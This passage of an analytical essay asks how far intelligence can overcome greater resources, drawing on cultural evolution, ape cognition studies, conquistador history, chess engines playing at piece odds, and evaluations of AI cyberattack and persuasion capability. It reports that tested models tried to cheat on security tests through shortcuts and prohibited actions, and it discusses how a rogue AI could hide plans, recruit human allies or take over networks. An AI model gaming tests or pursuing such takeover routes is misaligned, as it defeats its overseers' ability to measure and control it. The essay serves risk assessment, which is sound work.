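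Grace cites *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard source for this view of human success, though she says she hadn't read it. Henrich argues that people depend on *cumulative culture*, a stock of tools and know-how that grows over generations until no individual could have invented it. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate after preparing it in a way that made it safe. Burke and Wills didn't know the method, and they grew weaker and died despite eating their fill.

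Henrich also imagines two groups to compare intelligence with social contact. The Geniuses come up with a certain invention once in 10 lifetimes, and the Butterflies only once in 1,000. Each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. If a friend has the invention, an attempt to learn it succeeds half the time. In the long run, 18% of the Geniuses have the invention, compared with 99.9% of the Butterflies, whose extra friends more than make up for their being a hundred times worse at inventing.

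Henrich chose these numbers to make his point, and the result changes if the Geniuses also have ten friends. If each generation learns from the one before, more than 90% of the Butterflies have the invention by the sixth generation, while the sociable Geniuses reach that level by the third. Their intelligence hardly changes how many people eventually have the invention, but it halves the time needed to pass 90%.

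A model that Henrich published in 2004 goes further and implies an exchange rate between learning ability and numbers. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary by an amount β, so a few surpass the person they copied. In each generation the group's average skill changes by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N).

If α is 8 and β is 1, skill accumulates in groups of more than about 1,700 people and decays in smaller ones. If people learned better and α fell to 7, about 600 people would be enough. In this model, that improvement in learning makes up for losing nearly two-thirds of the population.

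Henrich used the model to explain why the few thousand people of Tasmania seem to have lost bone tools and warm clothing after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. But Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence doesn't support a link between a population's size and the complexity of its culture. The exchange rate therefore follows from Henrich's assumptions, and nobody has confirmed it in a real population.

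### Children and apes

If humans owe their position to culture, they might differ from apes mainly in skills for learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children, who were too young for school, should have done better on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans are specialised for culture.

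Each child and ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities, and causes and effects, while the social ones involved communicating, learning from others and understanding their intentions. These are the percentages of correct responses, with some of the individual tasks:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
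| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but scored about twice as high on the social ones. The largest gap by far was in learning from a demonstration. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general factor, unlike IQ test scores. They conclude that humans don't simply have more "cerebral horsepower" than apes.

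The children's age partly explains this pattern, however. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. Six-year-olds would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too, but they would also have absorbed more human culture, so their results would have been hard to interpret. The percentages for social and physical tasks aren't directly comparable either, because the children and apes could succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

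Herrmann and colleagues also acknowledge another explanation. The children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes and effects, so humans may have a general ability to understand causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to general intelligence than to a special talent for social life.

Researchers have since used all or part of the same set of tasks on ten more primate species and on parrots, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that macaques and baboons scored about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found much the same for ravens. Either these animals are about equally intelligent, or the tasks are too crude to separate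 them. Until researchers know which is true, the scores can't be used as the intelligence axis of a returns curve for animals.

Many people would reply that culture itself depends on a cognitive difference. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn a few things from one another, but they haven't accumulated anything like human technology. *Set Sail For Fail?*, Nintil's essay on AI risk, similarly argues that lizards would never build a civilisation, no matter how many there were or how long they had. In Henrich's model, an animal that almost never learns from a demonstration has such a large α that no realistic population could make up for it.

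I find no good answer to this in Grace's objection.

Intelligence includes the ability to learn, and so to learn from others, which means it does help explain human control.

The reply makes the last step of the argument harder to support, though. If a cognitive difference let humans start accumulating knowledge, the benefit was enormous, but a further cognitive gain of the same size may not bring a similar benefit. Learning to read gives a person access to a whole library, for example, while learning to read twice as fast doesn't give them access to any more books. To benefit as much as humans did, an AI system would need some new advantage comparable to culture, not just more of the ability humans already have.

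### Nations and individuals

Intelligence might also matter more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to a country's. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Jones suggests that people with higher IQ scores save more, cooperate more and support better economic policies, which benefits everyone around them.

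A stronger correlation among countries than among individuals doesn't establish that people benefit from their neighbours' intelligence. Suppose each IQ point adds €500 to a person's income, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of €30,000. Among individuals, IQ and income would have a correlation of only about 0.24. If we compared country averages instead, the luck of millions of people would cancel out and the correlation would be almost perfect, even though each point still added €500 and nobody benefited from a neighbour's intelligence.

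Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider avoided this problem in 2010 by comparing the size of the effects. They found that one IQ point went with about 1% higher wages, and calculated that this effect could explain only about a sixth of the income inequality between countries. They took this as a sign that cognitive skills matter more for groups than for individuals.

The data on national IQ are very poor, however. Much of this research relies on figures compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen. Lynn believed in innate racial differences in intelligence. Their 2002 book gave IQs for 185 countries but had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from nearby countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average in sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In a 2010 systematic review, Jelte Wicherts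 and colleagues got about 82, but doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. Rebecca Sear concluded in 2022 that such datasets are not accurate, unbiased or comparable.

More accurate test scores wouldn't establish whether intelligence makes countries richer, because richer countries have better schools, food and medicine, all of which can raise scores. The average score of Dutch conscripts on one test rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Institutions also affect income. The average income in South Korea is now more than twenty times that in North Korea, and nobody attributes the country's division in 1945 to a difference in intelligence.

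Even if Jones is right, an agent can produce benefits that spread to everyone without gaining control itself. Trevithick's engines made Britain more powerful without making Trevithick more powerful. Grace expects something similar of AI systems. People would sell the systems' work, and the earnings would go to the systems' owners.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Military conquest is a more direct test of small groups against large ones. Kokotajlo, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes three cases from the early sixteenth century:

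- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and ruled through puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean. His enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did.

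Kokotajlo doubts that technology is the whole explanation. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Europeans also had more strategic and diplomatic cunning, gained from experience of earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI system could take over from a tiny base with real but not overwhelming advantages. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books hadn't changed his overall opinion.

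Historians usually give less credit to the conquerors' talents. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall counts the idea that a few exceptional men achieved the conquest among the myths, and stresses disease, steel weapons and divisions among the local peoples. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had entered the capital, that it killed his allies too, and that disease didn't help Albuquerque. These are good replies for Mexico and the Indian Ocean but not for Peru.

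Local allies are a bigger difficulty. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards were about 1% of their own side. The battle was between two large armies rather than a small group and a large one, and a small group ended up in charge of the winning army.

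Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures, but some were serious. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men with similar weapons and experience into Florida, where there was no emperor to take hostage, and only four survived. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513, so he never completed his plan to control the region's trade. The surviving accounts are also a problem. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war, and these writers also had good reason to exaggerate their own cunning.

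These cases don't measure how much control intelligence gives, because there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo says only that a lead in intelligence might "perhaps" work like a lead in experience. The cases do undermine the reassuring assumption that an AI system would have to overcome the combined resources of all humanity. Some people might fight on its side, as the Tlaxcalans fought for Cortés.

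### When intelligence can be copied

A society needs about twenty years to raise and educate another engineer, but a company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its hardware allows. For AI, intelligence and numbers are therefore no longer separate advantages. If a data centre can run 10,000 copies of a model as capable as a good engineer, each working ten times as fast, it can do the work of 100,000 engineers. Grace counts about that many people in the Manhattan Project, though the copies would still need someone to do physical work such as pouring concrete.

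In a passage quoted in *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo expects superintelligence to take this collective form by default. Nintil illustrates it with an imaginary version of Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember everything and think 100 times faster than ordinary people. Real companies lose much time to meetings, staff turnover and office politics. Nintil argues that a company without these problems could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time, even without radically new technology.

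A group of copies has weaknesses that a group of different people doesn't. Suppose 101 voters answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the voters are identical copies with the same information, they will all make the same mistakes, and the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The *Commentary* adds that a system might hesitate to copy itself because it might not be able to fully predict how the group would behave.

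Copies also need hardware. Nintil noted in 2022 that GPT-3, an early language model, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, so a larger system could copy itself only to big data centres, which their owners could secure. Reviewers of the essay objected that developers might compress models or spread them over many machines.

Copying therefore strengthens the claim that a large population of AI systems could outweigh humanity, whether gradually or in a coordinated takeover. It gives much less support to the claim that a single mind could outwit everyone. Grace also treats the total amount of thinking as central. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

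### The comparison with corporations

Corporations already combine the intelligence of many thousands of people. Grace rewrites the standard argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems. In this version, corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match humanity's, and corporations can do things far beyond any individual. The argument then implies that they will destroy humanity or take control of its future, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem.

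Someone might answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough. Grace responds that the argument about AI should then mention these conditions and show that AI systems differ. They plausibly do in some ways, since employees can resign, refuse orders or talk to journalists, and a company can't double its workforce in an afternoon. But whether copies of an AI system would be more loyal to one another than employees are to a company depends on the copies' motives, which a returns curve doesn't measure.

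At least one corporation has conquered a country. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, after conspiring with the commander of the much larger opposing army. The company went on to govern much of India with its own army. But it still depended on a charter that the British Parliament renewed every twenty years, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories.

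## How much material skill can replace in chess

Nobody measured how intelligent either side was when Clive won in Bengal, so we can't use his victory to work out how many soldiers a lead in intelligence is worth. Chess is one of the few contests in which we can measure each side's skill (by Elo rating), its resources (by its pieces) and the result (by the score). At *piece odds*, the stronger side starts with one or more pieces removed. If a player rated 1,800 scores 50% against one rated 2,400 who starts without a knight, the knight makes up for 600 points of skill. This gives us an exchange rate between material and skill, although chess skill is only a proxy for intelligence.

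### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, and argued that you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster if given an extra queen.

The evidence was a series of games on the website Lichess against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. It played at the site's strongest setting and took one second per move. titotal's own rating was about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. In an ordinary game, the Elo formula would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. These were the results at piece odds:

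| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Games titotal won | Rating that would do as well without odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | About 50 | 2% | About 2,750 |
| Two bishops | 4 described | 50% | About 3,550 |
| Queen | 10 | 90% | About 3,900 |

By this measure, the queen made up for about 2,800 points of skill. But few games were played, and two wins out of four are compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. titotal also played a few games with only a knight missing and lost them all.

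titotal won by avoiding serious blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. Using the traditional values of 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. After both sides trade off all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook was much less useful because it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

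titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance in resources that no intelligence can overcome, so a rogue AI's victory over humanity isn't "obvious", particularly if people catch it early. titotal didn't claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict, and thought it would have to be far more than 30% more people.

The large value of the queen doesn't fit well with estimates that titotal quotes from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who had played many games at knight odds against his students. Kaufman estimated that a knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 when the weaker player is rated 1,800, 300 at 1,100, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces so often that one extra piece hardly matters. If a knight is worth only 300 points to someone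 of titotal's strength, it is strange that a queen is worth 2,800.

### Programs trained to give odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers have made versions for piece odds, where the program starts without one or more of its pieces, and anyone can play them on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's early announcement *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the version that starts without a queen at only about 1,800 on Lichess's scale for rapid games.

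The program's results against grandmasters soon improved. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, it lost 7–3 to David Navara at knight odds in March 2024, in rapid and blitz games (blitz gives each player a few minutes per game). After the developers adapted it to odds play, it beat Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5 at similar speeds. In January 2025, it lost 4.5–3.5 to Joel Benjamin, who had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move.

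Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a larger test at long time limits, held on 29 November 2025. Nineteen strong players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and ran on home computers, one of which played up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2,166.

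A *performance rating* is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal the actual one. Eighteen wins and eight draws are worth 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Solving the Elo formula for the difference in ratings gives

400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155.

Leela therefore performed at 2,321, which is 155 points above the field's 2,166. With so few games, chance could easily have moved that figure by 100 points either way.

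Leela performed better against the titled players, at 2,417, partly because it often allows an early draw by repetition when it is still behind. Weaker players tend to accept the draw, while stronger ones play on. Many of the players were also aged 12 to 23, and young players who are improving quickly tend to be better than their ratings.

The people who won had to play almost perfectly. Lichess scores players' accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. They mostly lost through errors that added up gradually in complicated positions, sometimes when they were short of time, rather than through an obvious blunder.

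### Break-even ratings

A break-even rating is the strength at which someone would score 50% against Leela at a given handicap. The developers have published these estimates:

| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent's time | Scale | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | FIDE | About 2,600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | FIDE | About 2,400 |
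| Queen | 5 minutes, or 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | FIDE | About 2,350 |
| Queen | 1 minute + 1 second per move | FIDE | About 2,550 |
| Queen, Leela playing White | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Lichess blitz | 2,767 |
| Queen, Leela playing Black | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Lichess blitz | 2,607 |

The knight and rook estimates come from the Jerusalem report, but the players there had only two games at knight odds, and Leela won both. The queen estimates come from the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, where Kaufman reported Lichess figures from games in March and April 2025. In those games, moving first was worth 160 points to Leela.

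FIDE and Lichess ratings aren't interchangeable, because they come from different groups of players. In a 2026 challenge, Leela's performance rating against the same people at the same speed was 2,582 on the FIDE blitz scale, 2,860 on Lichess's and 3,036 on Chess.com's. The queen-odds estimate of 2,767 on Lichess therefore doesn't mean that beating Leela takes a stronger player at queen odds than at knight odds.

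The results also suggest piece values that differ from the traditional ones. Counting a particular pawn as 1, the Jerusalem report estimates that at the start of a game a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. This puts a rook three points below two bishops, instead of the traditional one point. The larger gap fits titotal's experience of losing nearly every game at rook odds but winning about half at two-bishop odds. If people still disagree about the value of chess pieces after centuries of study, it will be much harder to agree on the value of money, soldiers or legal authority.

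### Thinking time

An opponent's thinking time can matter as much as a piece. The Leela Chess Zero project compared the Jerusalem results with blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, who mostly had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Against these much stronger players, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, a performance rating of 2,909. That was almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, although Leela moved quickly both times. The extra time in Jerusalem was therefore worth about as much to the human players as a knight is to one of Kaufman's 1,800-rated students.

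Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played three matches against Leela, which started each game without one of its pieces. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he drew the match at queen odds, with about a minute per game, and lost the two blitz matches, 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

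In early 2026 Leela's developers tried a handicap in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games. Players at first had three minutes with no extra time per move, and Leela scored over 86% in 300 games against strong opponents. The organisers then added one second per move, which lowered Leela's performance rating by over 100 points. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14 after a losing first day, while several other grandmasters failed.

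Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, finds fast games unconvincing because anyone can make silly mistakes in blitz, and asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agrees that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He answers that titled players are hard to recruit for slow games with small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect when players have more time.

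The use of fast games is a flaw in the evidence, but it also makes the results relevant to some arguments about AI. Some of titotal's readers pointed out that an AI would think much faster than people. In a takeover that lasted a few hours, people would be playing something like blitz. If AI systems accumulated control over decades, the Jerusalem results would be the better comparison.

### Biases in the online games

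By December 2025 the odds programs had played over a million games on Lichess, but most of these were not controlled tests. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that analysed games with two or more pieces missing, suggests that the data may make Leela look too strong. Some people stop playing once they start winning, or move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing often want another try. Leela moves quickly, which tempts its opponents to move quickly too. The games don't affect anyone's rating, so people may also resign in positions where they would normally play on. At one handicap, a single user who played more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in the results.

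The post's author guesses that these effects inflated the estimates of Leela's rating by a couple of hundred points. Practice lowers the estimates. A reader with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2,470 lost the first games at queen odds but kept playing for about 70 games, until their score was above 50%. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems by offering prizes and fixing the number of games in advance, but it was very small.

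### Why the same missing queen gave opposite results

titotal, rated about 1,100, won 90% of games at queen odds against Stockfish. Against Leela at queen odds, players rated 2,350 only break even in blitz. Applying the Elo formula to that figure gives a player of titotal's strength less than one chance in 1,000. Even if unlimited thinking time were worth 600 points, the expected score would be only about 2%. Stockfish and Leela are about equally strong in ordinary chess, so general chess skill can't explain this difference.

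The explanation is that Stockfish looks for the move that does best against perfect replies, while the Leela versions look for moves that people are likely to answer badly. Suppose an engine that is behind can set a trap. If the opponent misses it, the engine wins a rook, worth 5 points, and otherwise it loses a pawn. If the opponent misses it with probability *p*, the average gain is

5p − 1 × (1 − p) = 6p − 1.

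The trap is worth setting if opponents miss it more than one time in six. Against an amateur who misses it 80% of the time, it gains 3.8 points on average. An engine that assumes its opponent will reply perfectly won't set it. If that engine is a queen down, it will lose, because every sound move leads to a slow defeat.

Leela's developers taught it how people make mistakes by training it on games against programs that imitate human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes the method for knight odds. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, says each version took 100,000 to 500,000 games to train. The version with missing pieces always played the same colour, so it learned to play at a handicap with that colour and to predict human moves with the other.

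The developers also had to change how Leela searches for a move. An engine of this kind explores a tree of possible continuations and gradually spends more of its effort on the replies that look best for the opponent. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, stopped this adjustment for the opponent's moves after a set number of visits. From then on, the search chose the opponent's replies in the same proportions as before, including the mistakes. Joshi compared both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

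| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search: games won | Search with imperfect replies: games won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation improved the engine's results at first and then made them worse, because the engine found the refutations of its own traps and stopped setting them. An imperfect opponent may never play those refutations. When the engine combined search with a realistic model of its opponent, more computation kept improving the results over the range that Joshi tested.

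Assuming too weak an opponent is also a mistake. If an engine sets the trap in the example above on the assumption that 80% of opponents will miss it, but only 10% do, it will lose 0.4 points each time. Kolby McGowan, another contributor to Leela, explains in the discussion with Kaufman that newer versions also use some ordinary search, which prevents most blunders of this kind. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could improve further by using its opponent's past games.

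### The exchange rate depends on mistakes

Leela is rated over 3,600 in ordinary chess, but when it plays blitz without its queen, it breaks even against opponents rated about 2,350. The queen therefore makes up for roughly 1,250 points against Leela, compared with 2,800 against Stockfish in titotal's games. These figures are rough because engines and people don't play each other often enough for a reliable common scale. The exchange rate between skill and resources can therefore change by more than a factor of two without any change in the engine's general strength.

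How much material skill can replace also depends on the player who has more material. A player who never made mistakes would win every game with an extra queen, however good the opponent was. In the discussion with Whittington, Graham Laight says that Leela can't win or even draw at queen-for-knight odds unless the human blunders. Intelligence can replace missing material only because people make mistakes and some opponents are better than others at provoking them.

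titotal's main conclusion survives, but the example of the queen doesn't. There are still handicaps that Leela can't overcome. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat it after about nine attempts when it had neither bishops nor knights. But the handicap an amateur needed was much larger than the Stockfish games suggested. titotal had even noticed the reason, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing traps that suited the opponent.

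A test of how well an AI system can overcome human advantages may show only what the system can do so far if it hasn't practised against people who have those advantages. This was true of titotal's games. Stockfish was already superhuman, but its failure at queen odds was poor evidence of what another program of the same strength could do.

### Beyond the chessboard

Patel's complaint that games isolate strategic reasoning applies particularly well to chess. Both players can see the whole board, neither can add pieces except by promoting a pawn, and pieces can't change sides. Outside chess, an intelligent agent has more ways to make up for a lack of resources. It might hide its plans, invent a weapon or persuade some of its opponents to work for it, as Cortés did. One of titotal's readers argued that a superintelligence wouldn't let people discover the conflict until it had already won.

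These possibilities don't all favour the more intelligent side equally. People can also invent weapons and form alliances, and they have most of the factories and laboratories. An AI that is hiding may not know how closely people are watching it. Still, a larger range of possible actions generally favours whoever searches it better. The same is true in chess, where people with extra material try to trade pieces because Leela has fewer opportunities in a simple position.

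Other differences between chess and a real conflict favour the side with more resources. A queen gives a player only 30% more material, but humanity's advantage over a newly discovered rogue AI could be far larger. The AI might depend on people for electricity and hardware, and titotal notes that it would struggle to outthink a missile heading for its servers. Strong chess players also have to face Leela alone. If they could consult Stockfish, they would win easily at queen odds, which is why the organisers worry so much about cheating. In a real conflict, people could use computers, including less capable AI systems that they could trust.

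A chess player also has to keep making moves, even when every move makes the position worse. People can sometimes refuse to play, for instance by not giving an AI system access to a bank account or a laboratory. The nearest equivalent in chess is to aim for a draw. Pablo Restrepo, who replied to Kaufman's report on Nakamura, closed off the position in several games at rook odds and moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn. He drew five of his 14 games, by this or other means, and lost nine. People already control the world, so a draw that left things as they were would be good enough for them. However, refusing to use AI has a drawback that Restrepo's king moves didn't, because a company or country that refuses may fall behind one that doesn't.

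Rehearsal may be the most important difference. Leela could play hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitation humans, and losing one did no harm. No AI system can practise taking over the real world that way, and a simulation would be useful only if it predicted how people and institutions would react. Smaller tasks are easier to rehearse. An AI system can try to break into a copy of a computer network thousands of times, or learn from millions of conversations which arguments change people's minds.

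## What more capable AI systems achieve in hacking, persuasion and business

Researchers can give two AI models the same task, tools and permissions, run each ten times, and record how much further the more capable one gets, which is impossible with chief executives or prime ministers. Hacking, persuasion and business are also closer than chess to the ways an AI system might gain control. Most experiments compare only a few models, so "more capable" usually means newer or larger, though newer models generally score higher on broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

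### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to see how far a model can carry an attack without human help. The network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, in each run.

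AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the simulation and never finished it. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had failed it every time.

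Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 mainly by completing some attacks, rather than by getting much further in the ones that failed. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average.

A small gain in reliability per step can double the number of takeovers when an attack has many steps. Suppose each step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attack. Finishing all 32 steps 30% of the time then requires a 96.3% success rate per step, and finishing 60% of the time requires 98.4%, about two percentage points more. The results on short tasks fit this explanation. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview scored over 85% on AISI's isolated "apprentice" tasks, broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

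The steps aren't equally hard, though. If they were, an attacker who averaged 16 steps would finish about one attack in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none in ten. Zero in ten could be bad luck, but models also seem to get stuck at particular obstacles. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

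Running more copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower capability only if the model sometimes gets past every step. A run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker downloadable model, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If all 71 stall at the same obstacle, the attacker gains nothing. But if a model succeeds 30% of the time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

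Spending more money also allows longer attempts. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that it would have scored higher with a larger budget.

### A network that nobody defends

The simulation "The Last Ones" has no defenders, gives the model access to the network from the start, and doesn't penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems under these conditions, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Because nobody tries to stop the attacker, the simulation measures something close to absolute control, whereas an attack on a real bank would be a contest with the bank's security staff.

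If each step of an attack carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and shut the attacker out, an attack that otherwise succeeded 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time. A more capable attacker might set off fewer alarms, but skill at breaking in and skill at going unnoticed don't necessarily improve together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the security lab Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% on evasion and Sol scored 51%. The gain in breaking in was much larger. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

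Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own assessment, however, Astra wrote a working exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its simulations, but none of the posts listed on its blog by 25 November 2026 announced results from a defended simulation.

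Researchers disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a sudden jump. AISI found that it and GPT-5.5 both beat the existing trend in the length of security tasks models can complete, but couldn't say whether a faster trend had begun. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models are in line with long-term trends, but its example is a benchmark for repairing software, not attacking it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who noticed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. On "The Last Ones", both models succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

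Some of the scores may also reflect cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study in which all five models tried to get round the rules of security tests by taking shortcuts or prohibited actions. A high score could therefore come from a flaw in the test. The ability to find such workarounds is still relevant, because an AI system that tried to gain control would have no reason to follow the intended path.

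### Persuasion and model size

In persuasion experiments, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, read a message or have a conversation, and then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested how persuasive single messages were. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages about ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Persuasiveness increased with model size, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that already does both every time would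 have little to gain from being larger.

AI systems have more room to become persuasive in conversation than in single written messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to the change in opinion. At that rate, adding ten more points would take about two million times as much compute.

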